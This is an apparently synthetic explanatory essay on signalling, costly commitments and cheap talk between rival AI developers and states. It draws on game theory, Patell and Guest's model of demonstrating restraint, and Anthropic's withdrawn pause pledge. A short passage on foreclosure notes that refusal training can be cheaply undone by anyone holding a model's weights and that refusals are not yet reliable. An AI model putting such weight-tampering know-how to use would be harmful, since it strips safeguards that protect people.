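# Signals, intentions and giving up in the competition over AI

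## What are signals, and what do rivals in AI need to know about each other?

In international politics and in economics, signalling means conveying information that the other side cannot check for itself. A state moves troops to a border to show that it would fight over that border, and a company builds a factory to show that it will stay in a market. Governments and companies that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) also have to guess about their rivals, because they see only what those rivals release and announce, and some of what they buy. They base large decisions on these guesses. A government that expects a rival to overtake it will not want to slow its own developers down, while a company that believes a competitor has dropped out can spend longer on testing.

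Suppose a rival laboratory cancels an order for 100,000 AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run their models. The laboratory may have given up on the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. It may now be buying chips through intermediaries for a secret site. It may have found another supplier, or it may no longer have the money, electricity or import permission it needs. An observer who sees only the cancellation cannot tell which of these happened. Guessing wrong could lead the observer to relax while the laboratory continues in secret, or to speed up needlessly after mistaking a change of supplier for a hidden programme.

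In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, had delayed its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. Meanwhile, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was trying to switch from foreign chips to Huawei's. Either company's purchases from Nvidia, the main American supplier, could drop in the same way, but Zhipu would be short of chips and DeepSeek would be changing supplier. Neither would have given up. The same ambiguity arises in diplomacy. Evacuating civilians can be simple prudence, as The Japan Times (2023) pointed out, and still look like a step toward war.

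### Capability, intention and the belief that one can win

An observer might want to know what a rival can do, what it intends to do, or whether it still thinks it can win. Capability covers the systems a rival has now and those it could build with its chips, money and people. Intention covers questions such as whether it would stop if others stopped, and what it would use a lead for. The rival's estimate of its own chances is probably the hardest to learn, because it is a belief about the future and people inside the same organisation may disagree about it.

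Rivals can have good information about each other's capabilities and still not know each other's intentions. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Military scholars have concluded that President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he could not learn by counting missiles.

Resignation is a competitor's own judgement that it can no longer win. Exit means stopping work at the frontier for any reason, and either can occur without the other.

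| | Still works at the frontier | Has stopped work at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it can still win | An ordinary competitor | Exit without resignation: a laboratory halts training after an accident and means to come back |
| Thinks it can no longer win | Resignation without exit: a laboratory keeps training to hold its staff and investors, or to have something to bargain with | Resignation and exit: a developer closes its frontier programme and resells other companies' models |

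Resignation without exit is hard to detect because nothing visible need change when managers lose hope. When a rival exits without resigning, an observer may think it has given up for good although it has only stopped for now. The cancelled chip order is direct evidence about exit, but what it suggests about resignation depends on the observer's beliefs about why laboratories stop.

### Signals and indices

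In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, private information is what one side knows and the other does not, such as how well a laboratory's unreleased model performs. A player's type is the hidden characteristic that others try to infer. A laboratory might be the restrained type, which would match a rival's pause, or the aggressive type, which would use the pause to pull ahead.

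*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, while misperception is imperfect observation. The chip puzzle is a case of mistrust, because the observer may have seen the cancellation clearly, with the contract in hand, and still not know what type of rival signed it.

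A signal is an act or statement by which one side tries to change what another believes, as when a laboratory publishes a promise to test its models before release. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from what he called indices. Snyder writes in a 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, that signals come "on the cheap", whereas an index is too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. A data centre's electricity use is a good example of an index in AI, because a laboratory uses the power for its own needs and would find it hard to carry out a large training run without it.

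Snyder treats Jervis's signals and indices as the forerunners of what scholars now call cheap talk (statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody) and costly signals. The match is loose because costly signals presuppose a sender with a message, which an index need not have. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines them as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a penalty if it backs down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "signal" more broadly, for any observable output from which others draw conclusions, and points out that companies cannot choose which of their outputs others will read in this way. It is clearer to keep "signal" for the deliberate cases.

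The same act can change from an index to a signal. When a laboratory cancels an order without considering who is watching, the cancellation is an index. But if the laboratory knows that a foreign intelligence service tracks its orders, it can cancel to mislead the service and buy elsewhere. Jervis also studied this manipulation of indices. Because of it, a good index tends to lose its value once the rival learns that somebody relies on it.

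An index can also be accurate but have little to do with the question. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and nobody can fake a national grid. But Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that Chinese developers are limited by their access to advanced chips and memory. Electricity generation is therefore weak evidence that China will win in AI, though American commentators often cite it.

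A player's behaviour reveals its type only if other types would behave differently. In a separating outcome, they do. If only restrained laboratories would admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, admitting them identifies a laboratory as restrained. In a pooling outcome, the types behave alike, as when restrained and aggressive laboratories all sign the same safety pledge because signing requires no sacrifice. Pooling can be stable in the sense of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Universal signing is such an equilibrium if a laboratory that refused would only draw suspicion on itself. The chip puzzle also involves pooling, since a laboratory that has quit and one that has gone underground both cancel.

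### How far one clue should move an observer

Pooling is rarely complete, so most evidence is worth something. Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are those after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an observer puts the odds that a rival has quit at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and a rival that has quit is twice as likely to cancel a big chip order as one that has not. If the rival cancels such an order, multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives posterior odds of 1/2, a 33% chance.

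The ratio could be only 2 because rivals also cancel orders for reasons other than quitting. Suppose that 20 of 100 such rivals have quit, and that 80% of the quitters cancel their orders, which makes 16 cancellations. Of the 80 rivals still at work, suppose half are going secret, changing supplier or running short, and 80% of these cancel as well, which makes another 32. The other 40 cancel nothing. Quitters then account for 16 of the 48 cancellations, or one third, as before.

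In the invented numbers, rivals in some other kind of upheaval outnumbered those that had quit by two to one, both before the news (40 against 20) and after it (32 against 16). The observer can now rule out business as usual but has learned nothing about which of the four explanations is right. That requires evidence that is more likely under some of the explanations than under others. Power use is one candidate, since it should fall at a laboratory that has quit and hold up at one that has only changed supplier. The evidence from further clues multiplies in the same way, provided the clues are independent of one another.

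The answer also depends on the starting point. Someone who began at even odds would end at 2 to 1, or 67%, on the same evidence. People do start with different expectations, and according to Snyder, a central finding of Jervis's later work is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo adds that personal biases and organisational interests influence which indicators people find credible, and predicts that political leaders and intelligence services will differ. Two offices of one government could read about the same cancelled order and disagree more than they did before.

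### The players, and how close they stand

The main players are the governments of the United States and China and a handful of developers in each country. The American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is also a start-up. CSET warns that the companies doing most of the innovating may have interests at odds with those of their home state, so a country can't be treated as a single player.

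Competitors in AI may also have different goals. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan describes American developers as intent on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do basically any cognitive task a human can. He calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" because its policymakers mainly want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices. If Chan is right, an American observer could easily think a Chinese developer uninterested in AGI had given up on it, when the developer was never pursuing it.

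The size of the gap has become a policy question. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. American developers have built every model at the frontier of that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might reach nine months. By then, the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers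 had hardened their models against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, also trail closed ones. Epoch AI separately puts this gap at an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. The two gaps overlap because Chinese companies lead the open-weight field. But the seven-month figure averages over a longer period, so the difference between the numbers does not mean that China has caught up by three months.

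Developers release models in jumps, so a lag measured in months depends on the starting point. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that one can count from the frontier model just above the laggard, from the one just below, or from a smooth curve through them all. In Epoch's table, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. It was five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025, and more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, which scored 150 that August.

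Other measures make the race look nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. These figures are compatible with a gap of many months. Epoch's 8-point gap is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, so the same gap can be reported as 5% or as four months.

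How a model compares with its rivals also depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking in July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

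All of these comparisons rely on public models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they understate the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article also cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of that gap. Six to nine months seems a fair estimate of the lead for late 2026, and it is more likely too short than too long.

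Rosenstock lists workers, consumers and regulators alongside competitors as audiences for what a company does, and investors belong on that list too. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion, on revenue of $105 million the year before, according to CAISI's assessment of the company's GLM-5.2 model (2026). Managers at a company valued that highly have a strong reason to look like contenders, whatever they privately think of their chances.

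Outsiders nonetheless try to infer private beliefs from public conduct. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that American developers are "clearly worried" about Chinese competition. He argued that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models if they did not see a serious threat. He may well be right, but Moonshot was offering K3 far below the price of competing models, and an executive who feared only for prices would lobby just as hard as one who feared losing the lead.

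## When does paying a cost prove a rival's intentions?

An act that costs a rival more than lobbying does might reveal more about its intentions. But a high cost is not enough, because an aggressive rival may accept it as readily as a restrained one. The cost has to be one that only a restrained rival would accept.

Write b for what a sender gains if the observer believes it, and m for what the signal costs the sender. The signal separates the two types if both of these conditions hold:

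b(restrained) ≥ m(restrained)

b(aggressive) < m(aggressive)

If both types face the same cost m, the conditions reduce to b(aggressive) < m ≤ b(restrained). Such a cost exists only if the restrained type gains more from winning the observer's trust. If both types gain equally, the signal has to cost the aggressive type more. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, for example, schooling doesn't make workers more productive, but it costs able workers less, so employers can still learn something about a worker's ability from a diploma.

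Threats often satisfy the condition. Suppose a resolved state values a disputed island at 30 and a bluffing state values it at 10. If a naval exercise costs 20 and would make the rival withdraw, only the resolved state will hold one.

Suppose a state is about to become militarily dominant and wants to persuade a rival that it means no harm. The rival is considering a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a shift of power before it happens. The war would cost the rising state 10, so avoiding it is worth 10 to a restrained state. Avoiding it is worth 30 to an aggressive state, which would later gain another 20 by exploiting its dominance. If the signal is a sunk cost of 5, both types will pay it. At 15, only the aggressive state could profit from paying, so paying would reveal its aggression and neither type would do it. At 35, neither would pay. No sunk cost can distinguish the two types,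 because the aggressive state has more to gain from looking harmless.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. Or the leader can tie their own hands by creating audience costs, the punishment that voters or other states will inflict if the leader goes back on a public threat or promise.

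Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls now | Sunk cost: building a military base abroad | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which recoup part of their price if war comes |
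| Cost falls later | Installment cost: guarding and staffing the base | Tied hands: a public vow that voters will punish the leader for breaking |

Installment costs can be as large as the sunk costs that come before them. According to Quek, the special infrastructure for holding nuclear weapons at existing local airbases costs $384 million in total, and maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. But a state can stop paying installments, so an observer has to judge whether the payments will continue. The sender may also need to tie its hands to make future payments believable.

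Paying a reducible cost makes it less costly for the sender to do what it has said it will do. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base, which would have reduced American losses in a war without improving the odds of winning it. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and this was among the last intelligence Khrushchev received before he decided to propose a settlement. Quek thinks reducible costs help explain why states so often signal resolve with gestures that cost little and barely affect the fighting, a puzzle that Jervis raised.

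Most real signals combine several mechanisms. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens next, but it also makes fighting more attractive by raising the chance of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models both effects together and finds that bluffing can occur in equilibrium, which it does not when a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands.

### What people believe when they see a cost

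Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each took part in just one of four experiments and saw one cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly".

In the sunk-cost experiment, X had paid this amount and could not recover it. With tied hands, X would pay only if it failed to carry out the threat. In the installment version, X would pay over time whether or not it carried out the threat. In the reducible version, X had already paid but would get everything back if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

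| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it. In the other three experiments, the rating fell slightly at a cost of 2, but the drop could have been due to chance. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, since a determined sender would have sent a bigger one. A high cost clearly raised the rating in the sunk-cost and reducible-cost experiments, and raised it more modestly in the tied-hands experiment. For installments, the difference between a high cost and no cost was not statistically significant.

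The zero-cost column is a reason for caution. Participants in all four experiments read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore moved the ratings by 1.34 points, more than the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added. Ratings rose most steeply with reducible costs, but they started from the lowest base and ended almost level with those for tied hands. The experiments also measured only what people believe about a threat. They did not test whether people who send such a signal would follow through, or whether a promise of restraint would work in the same way.

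### Early applications to AI

In 2023, CSET made an early attempt to apply the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands were public commitments to test models, government policy statements and votes in international bodies. Licensing rules and large investments in test facilities would be sunk costs. Governments could take on installment costs by submitting to ongoing verification or accounting for the AI chips in their data centres. For reducible costs, CSET suggested investing in more interpretable models, whose inner workings are easier to understand.

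This list of costs is useful, but it does not show which type of sender would refuse to pay them. A developer that wanted to dominate its rivals would also want to understand its own models, so spending on interpretability is weak evidence of restraint. Spending on test facilities is also weak evidence, because an aggressive government wants weapons that work too.

CSET warned that signals can hurt the sender more than it intended. For example, when the US government promotes "democratic AI", it risks alienating partners that do not share its values and being accused of hypocrisy.

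### Showing restraint before gaining the upper hand

The hardest case for costly signalling is a state that may soon be too strong for anyone to punish. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The adversaries fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to lastingly impose its preferred outcomes on everyone else. Patell and Guest call using such an advantage to destroy another country's sovereignty "trampling". They doubt that the advantage is possible, but a rival that believes it is might still attack first.

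Their model turns Fearon's game around. In the original, a defender tries to show that it would fight if challenged. In their version, State A tries to show that it would hold back:

1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows its own type, while State B knows only the odds.
2. A chooses how large a signal to send.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
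4. If B does not attack, A obtains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained A. For B it is worse than the war.

Setting c to 10 and V to 20 gives the earlier example, in which avoiding war was worth 10 to the restrained state and 30 to the aggressive one. Patell and Guest prove the general result that a sunk cost must exceed V + c, here 30, to deter an aggressive state from imitating a restrained one, but a restrained state will pay no more than c, here 10. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A pays them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

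A penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise can change A's behavior without revealing its type. If the penalty is 15, an aggressive A will accept it, wait for its advantage, break the promise and still come out 5 ahead. If the penalty exceeds 20, an aggressive A would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise, so both types accept the penalty and keep their word. In this pooling outcome, B doesn't learn which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because the aggressive type behaves like the restrained one.

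Patell and Guest find that a penalty can also distinguish aggressive states from others if we further assume that an aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused because a rival could catch up. Suppose an aggressive A would lose 12 by holding back, and the penalty for breaking its promise to do so is 35. If it accepted the penalty, it would lose 15 overall by breaking the promise or 12 by keeping it. Both are worse than the 10 it would lose in a war, so it refuses the penalty, which reveals that it is aggressive. B then starts the war that the signal was supposed to prevent.

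### Why today's penalties may not hold

Finding a large enough penalty is difficult because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The penalty has to deter America after AI has made it far stronger and perhaps far richer, when a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial. Audience costs may shrink as well. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country benefited, and other states could do little to a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think the loss of reputation would still deter America somewhat, but probably not enough.

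They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. Standard signalling models hold a player's type fixed, but governments and the people in them change. Suppose a restrained A has a probability p of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage. If B would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being trampled, then B should refrain from attacking only while p is at most 10/100, or 10%. In general, B should refrain only while p ≤ c/V(B), where c is B's loss from war and V(B) is its loss from being trampled.

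This threshold applies only if the later government wants domination more than it fears the penalty. A penalty that outweighed any possible gain would deter future governments of every type. The type shift problem is therefore serious mainly because the power shift problem makes such a penalty hard to find.

Patell and Guest suggest measures that America could begin now, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint or giving Congress more say over the use of force. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. All of these would raise the political cost of a breach somewhat, but how much would depend on the details. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a "significant armed conflict" as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week. An attack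 by AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

### Escrow and foreclosure

Patell and Guest propose escrow to create a larger penalty. America would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, because America hands over the assets at the start and gets them back if it keeps its promise. America would therefore recover its costs by holding back, unlike the sender in the experiments, which recovered them by fighting.

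If escrow returns America's assets on a fixed date, America can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing AI chips in a country where America has little control. American developers could keep using the chips remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. An aggressive America might try to take them back by force, but America would then have to attack both the host and its own main target at the same time.

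The size of the deposit is a harder problem, because a deposit large enough to deter a dominant America may be more than any Congress would approve. Patell and Guest raise the possibility of depositing prized historical artefacts, which would stay scarce even if AI made almost everything else abundant.

They also consider mechanisms that would punish America automatically. For example, a first strike could trigger a switch that cuts power to important military data centres. The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement had a roughly similar mechanism: UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an adversary might fake evidence of a strike to disable American systems, and the harsher the punishment, the more it would gain by doing so.

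A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible, so no penalty would be needed. America could build AI systems that lack the capabilities domination requires, or that reliably refuse to help with it. An adversary that was certain of the guarantee would not have to care about America's type.

Reaching that certainty is the main obstacle. The adversary would have to confirm that every AI system it knew of was safe and that no unknown system existed. To rule out secret data centres, it might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even an inspection of a known model could go out of date, because anyone who holds the model's trained parameters can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse requests. Even without such tampering, developers do not yet know how to make refusals fully reliable.

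A guarantee about today's AI systems might also fail to cover what those systems produce. They could contribute to ordinary research that later yields a weapon, or help to build a successor without those limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass its restrictions on to the next, but that would conflict with their need to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong. Foreclosure still needs more research before rivals can use it as a signal.

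### How uncertainty makes restraint easier to show

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the adversary is unsure about the future. The adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to trample rivals. It may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise has to hold only until then.

The rival that would lose 10 in a war and 100 if trampled attacks only if the risk of being trampled exceeds 10%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America would obtain one if so, and a 60% chance that America would then abuse it. The risk is 15%, so the rival attacks. If signals of restraint lower the chance of abuse to 40%, the risk falls to 10% and the rival has no reason to attack. But if the rival were certain that America would gain the advantage, the same signals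 would still leave a 40% risk, four times its limit.

The numbers are invented, but they show why imperfect signals could be enough. Patell and Guest regard this kind of uncertainty as the realistic case, which seems right. They add that the signals could also backfire, because a rival might conclude that AI-derived weapons were close if the Pentagon announced special rules for them. In the example, that would raise one of the first two probabilities while America was trying to lower the third.

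### Why threats are easier to believe than reassurances

The same difficulty arises outside AI. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares reassurance, in which a state tries to convince others that its goals are compatible with theirs, with coercive bargaining, in which it tries to convince them that it cares enough about something to fight for it. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder in three ways.

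Shifts in power make a rising state's promises less believable and its threats more believable. While it is weak, the state has good reason to cooperate whatever its long-term goals, since hostility could provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers knew that even a hostile China would have behaved cooperatively, so they could learn little from its cooperation. But a rising state that threatens to fight today will probably be even more willing to fight once it is stronger.

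Reassurance is also risky for honest states. A peaceful country that reduces its army becomes more vulnerable to everyone else, and may decide the signal is not worth the danger. A country that intends to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to do so, and the weapons it buys will be useful in the war. Audience costs also favour threats, although the evidence is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all. But in a 2025 survey experiment, which Patell and Guest cite, Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

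The third obstacle is that motives are ambiguous. China could want the South China Sea for its natural resources, for regional military power, for control of shipping or for national identity. The United States would worry much more about some of these motives than others, so China gains by claiming the least alarming one. Similarly, a government building a giant data centre would rather say it is for hospitals than for cyberattacks. In bargaining, states have more reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on whatever they value most. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe.

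Yoder's analysis still allows for reassurance. For example, the worried state can impose some limited opposition whatever the rising state does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so the rising state's friendly acts become more informative. The drawback is that a friendly state faces the same opposition.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies face a similar problem when they promise to put safety ahead of speed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked levels of AI capability to safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

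The pledge was a case of tying hands. It was easy to make, but the company would lose its reputation for caution by breaking it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought heavy public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious.

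The pledge was weak evidence of Anthropic's type from the start, though. The thresholds that might force a pause lay in the future, so an ambitious developer could also have signed, enjoyed the trust and withdrawn when the pledge became inconvenient. The policy also had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version extended the clause to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

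OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with such policies. Anthropic had hoped for this, since it wanted to start a "race to the top". But as more companies adopted these policies, observers could learn less about a particular company from its having one.

Anthropic's later conduct was better evidence of its intentions. In May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Keeping its promise now had a cost, although the company described that cost as reasonable.

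Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic also says it believes that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor, reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

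This is Yoder's point about honest senders. If Anthropic was right about its competitors, keeping the pledge would have hurt a sincerely cautious company and helped its less careful rivals. The power shift problem also appears here on a small scale, because honouring the pledge required little sacrifice in 2023 and more as models improved.

Dropping the pledge visibly reduced trust in Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that walking back promises harms a company even when it has a strong reason and the promises were never hard commitments. He noted that most mainstream coverage presented the change as Anthropic abandoning a core safety promise. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding despite the escape clause, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken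 their own policies.

Anthropic offered more transparency in place of the pledge. It now promises to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, an assessment of the overall risk from its models. It also kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive on closer study, because they had already thought a real pause unlikely and preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely grades its own work.

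The withdrawal is fairly little evidence of whether Anthropic is restrained or aggressive, because a cautious company that believed its own argument would have dropped the pledge, and so would one that wanted to move faster. A company bent on deception could have drawn less attention by keeping the pledge and then invoking the escape clause or denying that its models had reached the threshold. Withdrawing in public is therefore modest evidence of candour.

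It is much stronger evidence of how much a developer loses by breaking a promise. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, so it probably had more to lose than most of its competitors, and it still judged the damage worth accepting. Other developers are likely to break their pledges under similar pressure if only their reputations are at stake. Anthropic now says it will adopt some of the stronger safeguards only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. Until one of those conditions holds, it can leave out these safeguards without breaking a promise, so a rival can learn little about its intentions from their absence.

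## When can a promise that costs nothing be believed?

Anthropic risked its reputation when it dropped its pledge, but many statements in the AI race are cheap talk, such as an executive saying at a conference that he would like the industry to slow down. Such statements can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that listeners act on what they hear, and that a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker too.

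Suppose a laboratory discovers a flaw in the software that it and its rivals use to keep models off the internet. An accident at any of them could bring stricter rules for all, so the laboratory wants the others to fix the flaw and would gain little by inventing one. The others can believe the warning without proof. They have much less reason to believe the laboratory when it says its next model will be far better than theirs, because it would want them to think so even if it were false. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed when it is true but not when it is false.

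Even a self-signalling message fails if nobody listens. If rivals ignore everything a laboratory says, the laboratory has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the rivals are right to ignore it. Every game of cheap talk has such a "babbling" equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when both sides share a language and the speaker has no motive to lie, but it is easier to imagine between governments that have distrusted each other for decades.

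### How much a biased speaker can say

Usually the speaker's interests overlap only partly with the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in this case the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

Suppose an American laboratory knows how dangerous a new training method is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (disastrous). A Chinese laboratory knows only that every value is equally likely. It chooses a level of caution y and wants it to match the danger m. The American laboratory would like its rival to be more careful than that by an amount b, because a careful rival is also a slow one. Each side loses the square of the distance from its preferred level:

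Chinese laboratory's loss = (y − m)²

American laboratory's loss = (y − m − b)²

Suppose the bias b is 0.1. If the Chinese laboratory believed exact figures, the American one would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.6. The Chinese laboratory would learn to subtract 0.1, the American one would add another 0.1, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Vague words are easier to believe, because a speaker using them can lie only by exaggerating a lot.

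Suppose the American laboratory says "low" when the danger is below some boundary a, and otherwise says "high". After "low", the listener's best choice is the middle of the lower interval, a/2. After "high", it is (1 + a)/2. At the boundary the speaker must find both words equally good, so the level it wants there, a + b, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

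a = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3. "Low" leads to a caution of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65. If the true danger is 0.2, the American laboratory would like a caution of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "low". A third word would not help, since three intervals are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary reaches zero, and the laboratory would say "high" whatever it knew, so its message would convey no information.

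"High" covers 70% of the scale and "low" only 30%, so if someone profits from caution, their warnings are less precise than their reassurances. The model also assumes that the listener knows the size of the bias. In practice a rival has to guess it, and a rival that guesses 0.25 when the bias is actually 0.1 will ignore honest warnings.

### Promises to pause

A promise to pause is about what the speaker will do later, so the listener also has to ask whether the speaker would want to keep it. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker would gain by keeping it once the listener believes it. Whether a promise to pause is self-committing depends on the game. The table applies two of their examples to AI and shows one side's payoffs. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

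| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 7 | 9 |
| I race, the rival pauses | 8 | 8 |
| Both race | 6 | 7 |
| I pause, the rival races | 5 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (8 rather than 7) or races (6 rather than 5). A promise to pause is therefore worthless, because neither side would keep it, and even a side that believed its rival's promise would race.

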